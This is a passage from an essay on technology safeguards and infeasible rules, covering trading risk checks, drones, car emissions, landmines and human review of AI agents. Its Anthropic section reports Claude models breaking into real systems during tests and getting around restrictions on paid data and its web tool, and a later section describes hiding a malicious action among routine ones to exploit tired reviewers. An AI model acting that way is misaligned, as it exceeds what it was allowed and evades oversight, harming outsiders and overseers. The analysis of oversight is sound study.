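4. *Legal restrictions.* It rejects orders in a stock that an exchange has halted or that this client may not trade.
5. *Release.* If the order passes, the program sends it to the exchange. The broker's surveillance staff must receive an immediate report of any trade that results.

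The credit test amounts to a short inequality:

F + Σ wᵢpᵢqᵢ ≤ L

Here F is the value of the trades already made, L is the limit, and the sum covers every order still waiting, including the new one. For each order, p is the price, q is the number of shares, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is normally 1, because the SEC wanted brokers to count orders when clients enter them, not only when they result in trades. But many strategies place large numbers of orders and cancel most of them, so a broker with a reliable model of how many will go through may use a lower weight.

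Suppose a client has a limit of $1 million, has already bought $700,000 of shares, and has orders worth $200,000 waiting. It now orders 10,000 more shares at $20. If the program gives unfilled orders a weight of 1, the total is $1.1 million and the program rejects the new order. With a weight of 0.5, the total is $900,000 and the order goes through. The protection therefore depends on the broker's model as well as on the limit.

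An SEC example shows why a credit limit is not enough. A trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 mistakenly enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so both get the same result on the credit test, and only the price test would catch the error.

A duplicate test can also stop orders that the client meant to place. Lee warned that filters produce many false alarms when a strategy places and cancels a lot of orders. The SEC answered that brokers should take account of each client's usual trading. This reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real fault that resembles the client's normal behaviour.

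A machine can run these tests so quickly because each one only compares numbers or looks something up in a list. Using AI models to monitor other models is harder, because the monitor has to judge what an action means. The tests are also narrower than a good broker's judgment. A broker might call a client to ask why he was suddenly selling everything he owned, but the program passes any order within the limits.

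The delay has shrunk. Lee's figure of 125 microseconds was for a full set of checks, each taking five to ten microseconds. By the Chicago Fed's estimate of distance, a 125-microsecond delay was like moving the client's computer about twelve miles further from the exchange. According to A-Team Insight, Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Nomura were already claiming before the rule took effect that their checks added just two or three microseconds.

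Firms now do much of this work on specialised chips whose circuits they can configure for a single task. *FinHardBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can design such circuits, lists risk checking as a standard stage between computing a trading signal and executing the order, and says the chips respond in less than a microsecond. *Exstill* (2026) reports that the fastest recorded response to market data is 13.9 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), although this is the time to produce an order, not to run a broker's full set of checks. A 125-microsecond check would take about 9,000 times as long as that response, so the old filters would be a far greater handicap today than in 2010. As trading got faster, engineers had to keep making the safeguard faster, and the rule gave them a reason to do so.

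### Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its parent company had commissioned a paper, *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, that warned about brokers with insufficient real-time controls and supported the SEC's proposal. Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for just over a year when Knight's own controls failed on 1 August 2012.

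The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes an automatic router that Knight used to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. In late July, a Knight technician installing new code on the router missed one of its eight servers. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

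Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

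After that, 212 customer orders went to the eighth server, which kept sending small orders for each of them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold roughly $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight had checks, but most of them ran before orders reached the router. The customers' 212 orders were ordinary, and the fault occurred after that point.

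| What the SEC's rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| A block on mistaken orders just before they reach the market | No comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router |
| A block on orders beyond the firm's overall capital limit | A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, with no automatic block attached |
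| Sound procedures for managing technology | No written procedure for installing code on the router, and no second technician to check the work |
| Procedures for responding to a serious fault | None to guide the staff |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate for 2012 that did not say so |

The lack of a capital block was probably Knight's most costly omission. The firm took on an average of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions per second, so a block at $2 million would have stopped the router almost at once. Even a $500 million limit for the whole firm would have stopped it in under four minutes.

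Senior staff were also watching, and saw the positions growing soon after the market opened. Their monitoring screen showed only trades already made, fell behind when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. While trying to fix the fault, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg there as well.

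The Knight case supports building safeguards into the machine, because the human safeguards were too slow and the automatic ones that might have worked were missing. It also weakens the argument, because a well-known firm still lacked those automatic safeguards a year after the law had required them, and its chief executive had signed a certificate. A built-in safeguard still depends on an organisation to build it, put it in the right place and test it after every change. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

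Knight's failure is well known partly because it was so large. An order that a check blocks attracts no attention, so it is hard to tell how many similar disasters the rule has prevented.

### The flash crash and the trading pauses

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, while the SEC was still considering the rule, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered, in what became known as the flash crash. The staffs of the SEC and of the futures regulator, the CFTC, later attributed much of it to a single large sale. A fund manager had set an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace that depended on trading volume but not on price. High-speed firms bought some of the futures and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. As other traders withdrew, some shares traded at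 a cent and others at $100,000.

Pre-trade checks would probably have passed most of the orders that started the fall, because the seller could afford them and their prices were close to the market price at the time. The danger came from the combined effect of many firms' orders, which no single broker could see.

The futures exchange in Chicago had a safeguard for this, which automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices began to recover when trading resumed. From June 2010 the stock exchanges introduced a similar safeguard for individual shares, beginning with the largest companies. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped everywhere for five minutes.

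On 16 June one of these pauses stopped trading in the Washington Post Company after mistaken orders had moved its share price sharply, and in September the same thing happened to Progress Energy, an electricity company. In 2013 the exchanges moved to price bands, which also prevent trades too far from a share's recent price.

A program starts both the pre-trade check and the pause, but the check runs at the speed of the trading machines, while the pause halts trading so that people can look at what is happening. The pause was practical because a five-minute stop in one share does the market very little harm, even though a five-minute delay on every order would destroy high-speed trading.

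### The specialist's duty

Before trading was automated, each stock on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange had a human dealer, called a specialist, whose job included steadying its price. The specialist brought buyers and sellers together and had to help keep the market fair and orderly. When everyone wanted to sell, he was supposed to buy with his firm's money, within reason. Otherwise, he was supposed to trade for himself only when necessary to keep the market orderly. In return, he saw incoming orders before other traders did.

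The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) reports that trading on the New York Stock Exchange was mainly manual until October 2006. The SEC had pushed the exchange to automate by ending protection in 2005 for price quotes that only a person could accept. The exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1 per cent in January 2005 to 25.1 per cent in October 2009, as faster electronic markets took much of its business.

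In October 2008 the exchange replaced its specialists with "designated market makers", who still had a general duty to help maintain an orderly market. Unlike the specialists, they could trade freely for themselves, but they did not see other people's orders early. Their most measurable duty became quoting the best available price for a set share of the trading day. A firm could meet that target and still withdraw during the worst few minutes.

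Specialists were also using algorithms by then, so speed alone did not make the old duty impossible. But the duty was no longer worthwhile for a specialist with a quarter of the market, who had to support the price against sellers from the whole market without the privileges that once compensated for it. Cost and competition therefore weakened this norm in the same market where the pre-trade check became law.

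The public's loss is easy to exaggerate, because in the crash of October 1987 specialists had far too little money to hold prices up, and some of them sold along with everyone else. The trading pauses now do part of the specialists' job by interrupting sudden falls. But a pause does not provide a buyer, and nobody is obliged to buy on the scale that the old rule implied. Checking an order against a limit was easy to automate, but risking money in a panic was not mainly a technical problem, because a program could do it only if its owner was willing to bear the losses.

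### The SEC's proposal of June 2026

Rule 611 is the main rule of Regulation NMS, a set of reforms the SEC adopted in 2005. It generally forbids a trade at a worse price than another exchange is displaying and will honour automatically. If one exchange displays shares for sale at $10.00, for example, another normally may not sell them to a customer at $10.01. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposes to repeal Rule 611.

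The proposal would also amend Rule 15c3-5 but keep its pre-trade checks. The rule currently exempts brokers from most of these checks when they forward an order from one exchange to another to comply with Rule 611. The SEC allowed this in 2010 because another broker had just checked the order, and it still required the forwarding broker to screen for mistakes. Without Rule 611 the exemption would have no purpose, so the SEC would delete it and keep only a similar one for options.

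The SEC argues that technology has made Rule 611 itself unnecessary, not that anyone finds compliance impossible. In 2005 many links between exchanges were slow, and an investor could easily miss a better price elsewhere. Today fast connections join the exchanges, and brokers have a separate duty to seek the best terms reasonably available for their customers.

The SEC also blames the rule for raising costs. A broker may have to deal with whichever exchange displays the best price. This can keep small exchanges in business, and brokers have to connect to them and buy their data. Seventeen exchanges now trade these stocks, compared with eight in 2005, when Nasdaq was not yet formally an exchange. More than half of all trading now regularly takes place away from exchanges.

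The same proposal would repeal Rule 610(e), which requires exchanges to have their members avoid displaying a bid that equals or exceeds another exchange's asking price. When a bid is higher than an asking price, the prices are "crossed", and the SEC expects traders to clear this up within moments because anyone can profit by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher. The market would then rely on high-speed traders seeking profit instead of a rule. This should work well for popular shares, but one participant in the SEC's discussions warned that rarely traded ones could stay crossed all day because few people are paying attention to them.

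New technology is only part of the case against Rule 611. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, called the rule "a grave misstep", according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*. He was one of two commissioners who dissented when the SEC adopted Regulation NMS in 2005, before most of the technology that the proposal cites existed. The argument from new technology may still be right, but his earlier opposition is a reason to ask for evidence that the faster links protect investors as well as the rule did.

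The proposal also has critics in the industry. *SEC Urged Not to Degrade NBBO* (Basar, 2026) reported a call to protect the national best bid and offer, the best prices available across the exchanges at any moment. *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) said in October that the changes could come in early 2027.

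## The view that the technology should wait until it can comply

The SEC required pre-trade checks only after brokers had traded without them for years. A regulator can instead forbid an activity until the safeguard exists, which is how the judges at Nuremberg read the law on submarines.

One argument for waiting is that safety rules often protect people who bear the risks of a new technology but gain little from it, such as the coachman with the nervous horse. If the rule lapses because a machine cannot follow it, they lose their protection so that somebody else can use the machine. Holding the machine back leaves them no worse off than before. It also gives the developers, who know the technology best, a reason to find a safeguard, since they cannot profit until they do. Keeping the rule is also one of the few ways to find out whether following it is impossible or only expensive.

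### Drones and the duty to see and avoid

Pilots in the United States must watch for and avoid other aircraft whenever the weather lets them see. A drone has nobody on board to do this, and its camera usually shows only a small part of the sky.

In 2012, Congress first told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to bring drones into the national airspace, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. The FAA kept the duty to avoid other aircraft but had people on the ground keep watch. Under Part 107, its 2016 rule for drones under 55 pounds, a drone must give way to all other aircraft and generally stay below 400 feet. The operator or an observer must also be able to see the drone without binoculars. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the FAA relaxed other parts of the rule in 2021, such as by allowing some flights over people. Operators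 still needed an individual waiver to fly a drone out of sight.

This rule barely affects someone photographing a roof, but it removes most of a delivery company's reason to own a drone because, as FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* points out, it heavily restricts how far the aircraft can go and which customers it can reach. The rule is therefore burdensome for the photographer and infeasible for the delivery company, much as requiring a walker with a flag was burdensome for traction engines and infeasible for cars.

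An accident in January 2025 shows what the rule is meant to prevent. During the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, a man flew his drone more than 2,500 metres towards the flames and lost sight of it. The drone struck a firefighting aircraft and tore a hole in the wing. The crew landed safely, but the aircraft was out of service while the fire still burned.

Regulators want a substitute safeguard called detect and avoid. The drone, or a system on the ground, detects other aircraft, tracks them, and predicts whether any will come too close. If one will, the drone changes course. The easiest aircraft to detect are those that broadcast their position by radio, usually with equipment called ADS-B Out. Many small aircraft do not broadcast their position, so detecting them takes radar, cameras or microphones.

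An industry standard for smaller drones, ASTM F3442, measures such a system by its risk ratio:

RR = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

A near collision here means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The standard requires a ratio of at most 0.18 against aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.30 against those that do not. If 100 encounters would have ended in near collisions without the system, at most 18 may still do so with it in the first case and 30 in the second.

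Human pilots often fail to see other aircraft. J. W. Andrews of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had pilots fly cross-country without telling them that another aircraft would approach, and they spotted it in 36 of 64 encounters. The figures suggest that a machine that met the standard would keep lookout at least as well as an unwarned pilot, though they are not directly comparable because spotting an aircraft is not the same as avoiding it.

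In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would permit routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the proposal would also change right-of-way rules, requiring crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and flights in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. DroneXL (2026) attributes the rule's delay to the dispute over this provision rather than to bureaucratic drift.

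The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. It has a good case, because a pilot can hardly yield to a small drone he cannot see. In those encounters, the proposal's new right of way would come close to dropping the old duty to yield.

The FAA has missed every deadline for the rule. Congress set a deadline of September 2024 for the proposal, and the FAA issued it eleven months late. President Trump ordered the final rule by 1 February 2026, and Congress's deadline for it was 7 December. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that on 8 December the text was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, which had received it on 10 July.

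Some of the wait is therefore hard to attribute to safety concerns. Part 107 never stated the level of performance required for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Operators had to argue for waivers one at a time, and a company deciding whether to pay for better radar could not know what flights it would be allowed to make as a result.

### Carmakers and the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons) by the 1975 model year than 1970 models did, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Manufacturers risked a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car they sold over the limits. Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's main author, told the Senate that industries might be "asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time".

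Carmakers said compliance was impossible. The most promising device was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust with a thin coating of platinum and palladium inside. On the hot metal, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the coating, and refiners at the time added it to petrol, so the converters also needed unleaded petrol. Ernest Starkman, a vice-president of General Motors, warned that fitting converters to the company's whole 1975 range could conceivably stop production.

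The Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grant one extra year to companies that had tried in good faith to comply but lacked the technology. William Ruckelshaus, the agency's head, refused the extension in May 1972. In February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to him, reasoning that wrongly refusing an extension could do more damage than wrongly granting one, because a refusal might shut down much of a major industry.

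Ruckelshaus then granted the one-year delay but imposed interim limits, with stricter ones in California. The national limits still required cuts of about 63 per cent in hydrocarbons and 56 per cent in carbon monoxide from the 1970 level. General Motors put converters on nearly all its 1975 cars, and production did not stop.

Congress granted a further delay in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, and the EPA granted another in 1975 because of fears that converters gave off sulphuric acid. In 1977 Congress rewrote the timetable and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides to 1.0 gram per mile.

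| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Model year first required | Model year it took effect nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, later for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Phased in from 1994 |

The carmakers were right that they could not meet the limit on nitrogen oxides in 1976. Meeting it required a converter that also breaks down those gases and a sensor that keeps the mix of fuel and air within a narrow range, and such systems became common only around 1981. Their claim that they could not meet the 1975 limits on the other two pollutants was much weaker, because Honda had a new engine that met them without a converter. When American companies objected that this proved nothing about large cars, Honda modified a Chevrolet Impala, and it passed too.

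Congress threatened to hold back the car, but each time a deadline arrived, somebody found the threat too costly to carry out. The deadlines still had most of their intended effect, because companies had to prepare for the chance that the government would enforce them. Having a rival that could comply also helped the regulator greatly, since Honda had every reason to disprove what General Motors said. Before the Clean Air Act, carmakers had more reason to delay together. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

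### Blinding lasers and landmines

Waiting cannot make some weapons comply. A laser built to blind soldiers violates the norm against needless suffering when it works as intended. In October 1995, governments agreed to ban the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. No army had used such weapons widely, but China was already offering one for sale, and the United States was developing its own, which it cancelled that month.

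The ban is among the most successful in the law of war, but the armies that accepted it gave up little. They kept lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling an enemy, and the treaty does not cover blindness these lasers cause by accident.

Anti-personnel mines are a harder case because armies had relied on them for decades. A mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and it may still work long after the war is over. Governments first tried a substitute safeguard. Rules agreed in 1996 require at least 90 per cent of mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must disable most of the rest, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. This shortens the time these mines stay dangerous, but a child who steps on one in the first month is no safer.

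The Ottawa Convention of 1997 banned anti-personnel mines instead. More than 160 states joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million mines. The United States, Russia and China did not join. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2012, and for years kept to the ban even though their neighbour Russia was not bound by it.

They gave it up after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Ukraine, which could not legally leave during a war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, a step the treaty does not provide for. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in.

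Mines' ability to tell people apart had not changed, but these governments had come to think that they might need them, as one would expect from Scharre and Lamberth's emphasis on military value. Still, a ban that most of the world observes on a weapon so cheap and so useful to a weak army is a considerable achievement.

### Anthropic takes its evaluations off the internet

AI companies have also held things back temporarily. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside partner had built the test environments, which were supposed to be sealed but were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic later found a fourth such incident and concluded that none of the four would have happened if the environments had been isolated.

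Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly pausing its own, and pausing some of the riskier training for several weeks. Meanwhile it built a program that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed, though some training tasks still awaited human review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing some of their work, but neither was stopping.

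The next suspension was broader. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious misbehaviour on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on paid data and on its own web tool. The company called the impact minimal but switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that access would stay off until the company could guarantee control of its agents.

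Anthropic gave up the chance to test its agents on the live web, where customers use them. This is a real loss because the company thinks its training is not yet good enough for skills such as search and computer use, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), and those are the skills that a test without the internet can examine least well. In September, Anthropic had rerun one of the hacking incidents as a simulation. Its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and the company was cautious about what this implied for the real world. Isolation therefore protects outsiders during a test but makes the test a poorer guide to what the model will do after release.

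The company let its customers' agents keep their internet access, so the suspension cost it little revenue. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced that it has restored access. "Until we can control them" is also a less specific condition than the ones it used in the summer, when work resumed once a particular safeguard was running.

### Whether these technologies were easy to give up

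A sceptic will say that people hold back only technologies they don't much need. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law, writes in a Hoover Institution essay that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Even the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, which few armies badly needed, was weakened because many colonial powers claimed that it applied only to wars among Europeans.

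The objection that a technology should wait until it can comply is largely right for weapons, including blinding lasers and the return of landmines. It also applies to Anthropic's suspension, which affected tests but not sales.

It fits cars badly, because few products mattered more to the American economy in 1970, and the law still changed how every company built them. The difference seems to be whether rivals have to follow the same rule. Finland had no authority that could hold Russia to the same limits, whereas every company that sold cars in the United States, foreign or American, had to meet them, so none could win customers there by ignoring them. The FAA likewise controls all American airspace. A drone company in another country may learn faster in the meantime, but it cannot use what it has learned to undercut a law-abiding competitor in the United States.

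High value therefore does not rule out waiting if one authority can bind everyone who matters. Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because few weapons have greater strategic value and no world government stopped states from building them. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, counts 31 to 38 states that undertook or considered a nuclear weapons programme, most of which ended up without a bomb. But many of these states had an ally's protection or faced heavy pressure from one, and an AI company deciding whether to delay a release generally has neither.

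### The people who are harmed by waiting

Waiting can also lead to deaths. *Beyond Line of Sight*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that after a disaster the area that needs help or inspection may stretch for dozens of miles, far beyond what an operator can see.

Rwanda began delivering blood by drone beyond the operator's sight in 2016. Nisingizwe and colleagues reported in The Lancet Global Health in 2022 that the flights took about 50 minutes on average, at least 79 minutes faster than delivery by road, and that hospitals threw away much less expired blood. The study did not measure lives saved, but someone who is bleeding badly could die during a 79-minute delay. Rwanda has much less air traffic than the United States, so the same flights carried less risk there.

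Extensions also harm people. Each year's delay under the Clean Air Act meant that people breathed more exhaust. The unleaded petrol that protected catalytic converters also benefited people's health. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent, mostly because lead was being removed from petrol and from the solder in food cans. A cost-benefit study of converters in 1972 would have missed most of this benefit.

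Which victims get attention depends on the case. Everyone would hear about an airliner that hit a drone, but nobody can name the patients whom a faster delivery would have saved. With cars, the harm from enforcing the rule was easier to see, because laid-off workers can go to Washington while people with slightly worse lungs don't know whom to blame. A regulator who responds only to visible harm will probably hold drones back too long and allow polluting cars too soon.

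The objection is strongest when regulators hold the technology back everywhere, with no stated end. It is much weaker when they allow it where the danger is low, as Rwanda did, and specify exactly what developers must achieve before expanding its use.

### Restraint that leaves no record

Maas also argues that people who think restraint hardly ever works have not seen most cases of it. History books cover the weapons that armies used and the treaties that failed, but a machine that nobody built may leave only a memo in an archive, or no record at all. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

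He adds that people explain away the cases they do find. When a government drops a project because of its risks, later writers tend to assume that the project would never have worked and that the government would have pushed ahead with it if it could have. A sceptic who reasons this way will never accept a counterexample, because they conclude that any technology somebody held back wasn't worth having.

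This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues from submarines and bombers alone. But it does not show how often restraint succeeds, which would also require counting the times people tried it and failed. Rules that organisations drift away from, as Rasmussen described, also leave few records. Many of Maas's cases have little to do with safety. Nuclear aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries partly because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

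Maas does not claim that holding back AI would be easy or wise. Restraint was easier in the past when a project needed many years of work before it produced anything useful, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks AI has these features weakly if at all, and the first is missing because companies can sell each model while they build the next.

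## Whether people can review what AI agents do at their speed and volume

Customers already run AI agents on real code, accounts and files, so somebody has to supervise them now. The simplest way is for a person to approve each action, but this practice is going out of use. If developers dropped it only to save time, that is the third grade of infeasibility. If nobody could have kept it, because an agent that waits for a person at every step is hardly worth having, that is the second. Simple arithmetic helps to tell the two cases apart.

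### Seven hundred reviewers, or seven

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent takes 500 actions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to review an action. The number of reviewers the company needs is

R = n × a × f × t / h

The number of reviewers needed depends on the number of agents, how many actions each takes in a day, the share of actions that go to a person, the time per review, and how long a reviewer can spend on this each day. For example, if agents take 500,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews take about 4,170 hours a day. That requires nearly 700 reviewers working six hours each. If only 1 per cent of the actions go to a person, seven reviewers are enough.

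Seven hundred reviewers is less than one per agent. Whether they are worth paying for depends on how long people would have taken to do the work themselves. If each action would have taken five minutes by hand, a day's 500 actions would have kept one person busy for about seven days. Checking them takes a little over four hours, so the company still gets ten times as much done per hour of labour. If each action would have taken 30 seconds by hand, the company saves nothing, because checking takes just as long. Full review therefore limits the saving to the ratio between the time an action takes to do and the time it takes to check. Reviewing slow, skilled actions is a burden, but reviewing quick ones, such as opening a file or running a search, removes most of the reason to use an agent.

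Hiring more reviewers does less to reduce the time an agent spends waiting for approval. An agent that stops 500 times a day cannot finish its work if the average stop lasts more than about 2.9 minutes, because a day has only 1,440 minutes. A reviewer at a screen can answer that quickly, but not a programmer who has gone to lunch. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a mode in which a second model approves actions, and gave as the reason that users cannot start a large task and walk away if they must approve every file write and command. A large company could pay a night shift to answer the requests, but for a single programmer that would cost far more than the agent.

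### What people do with the requests

The calculation assumes that reviewers read what they approve. Anthropic reported in its first account of how it built auto mode that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. A reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99 per cent of requests if one in a hundred were dangerous.

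In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

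That decline is approval fatigue, but fatigue accounts for the smaller part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. They worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own at risk, and people guarding their employer's database would presumably look harder. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it wanted to change the default. Both are reasons to distrust the exact figure, but people would have to reject dangerous commands several times as often before per-action approval looked like a good safeguard.

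Outside the experiment, many users had been turning approvals off. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

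This looks like the drift that Rasmussen described. By the time Anthropic made automatic approval the default, many of its customers had already dropped human approval without replacing it, as Parliament did with the flag in 1878. Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, but the experiment suggests that few people review so carefully.

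Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. A plan describes the agent's work as a whole before it starts, which is easier to judge than one command out of hundreds. Some of the rejected plans were probably refused over taste rather than danger, so the 39 per cent figure is better evidence that people were paying attention than that they were preventing harm.

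Anthropic also reported that, among its business customers, people who used auto mode submitted about 25 per cent more finished code changes than those in manual mode. If manual approval explains the whole difference, it reduced output by a fifth, which is a real loss but leaves most of the technology's benefit intact. The comparison is rough, though, because the keenest users may have adopted auto mode first, and some people in manual mode had such broad rules that they hardly waited for approval. It also leaves out work that nobody would attempt under manual approval, such as the research that agents run overnight at Nuro, a self-driving company.

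### Turan's model of a tired reviewer

Asking for more approvals may make an agent more dangerous if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two guards for the same programming agent, one that sends five actions a day to a person for approval and one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second guard's reviewer is approving out of habit and may let a malicious action through, even though most people would call that guard safer.

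In Turan's model, an automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It sends an action to a person if the score reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise lets it run. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their attention starts to slip. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action at loads of up to 25 reviews, 60 per cent at 45, and 20 per cent at 65 or more. A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it run without review or if a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the guard's threshold sends more actions to the reviewer, so fewer dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer mistakenly approves more of them.

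Turan tested this on 125 hand-labelled actions: 42 that were safe, 52 that needed approval and 31 that a guard should block. Many were deliberately hard, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send to a person | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to a person |
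|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At each capacity, sending every action to a person was worse than sending only some. But the safest setting still sent well over half of the actions to a person, so the table does not support reviewing only 1 per cent. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The best share to review would probably be lower if fewer actions were dangerous.

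An attacker can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88 per cent of routine actions to a person let the attack succeed 40 per cent of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that sent 26 per cent did not tire the reviewer until there had been about 100 routine actions, and then it began to fail too.

Turan acknowledges that the reviewer's fatigue is simulated and that the main result follows directly from assuming it. No person took part as a reviewer. Three versions of a language model, prompted to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, also labelled the 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic version called 87 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe. If people disagree this much, hiring more reviewers will not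 help until someone decides which of them is right.

The model also assumes a single reviewer who never rests. If five people with a capacity of 25 each shared the 125 actions, none of them would tire, and by the model's own formula they would catch every dangerous action. The harm from sending every action for review therefore depends on the size of the staff, which an employer can change, as well as on the limits of human attention. But real reviewers miss dangerous actions even when fresh. If each catches 17 per cent of them, as in Anthropic's experiment, and their mistakes are independent, it takes twelve reviewers per action to catch nearly nine in ten. In practice twelve would catch fewer, because people tend to miss the same dangerous commands.

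### The calculation with tired reviewers

A person who spends 30 seconds on each action for six hours a day can review 720 actions. Sending only 1 per cent of actions to people cuts the number of reviewers to seven, but each still reads more than 700 requests a day. The table adds a limit of 50 reviews per person per day because, after roughly that many, Anthropic's testers were catching one dangerous command in twenty.

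| Share of actions sent to a person | Reviews a day | Reviewers at six hours each | Reviewers at 50 reviews each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500,000 | 694 | 10,000 |
| 8.5% | 42,500 | 59 | 850 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 7 | 100 |
| 0.4% | 2,000 | 3 | 40 |

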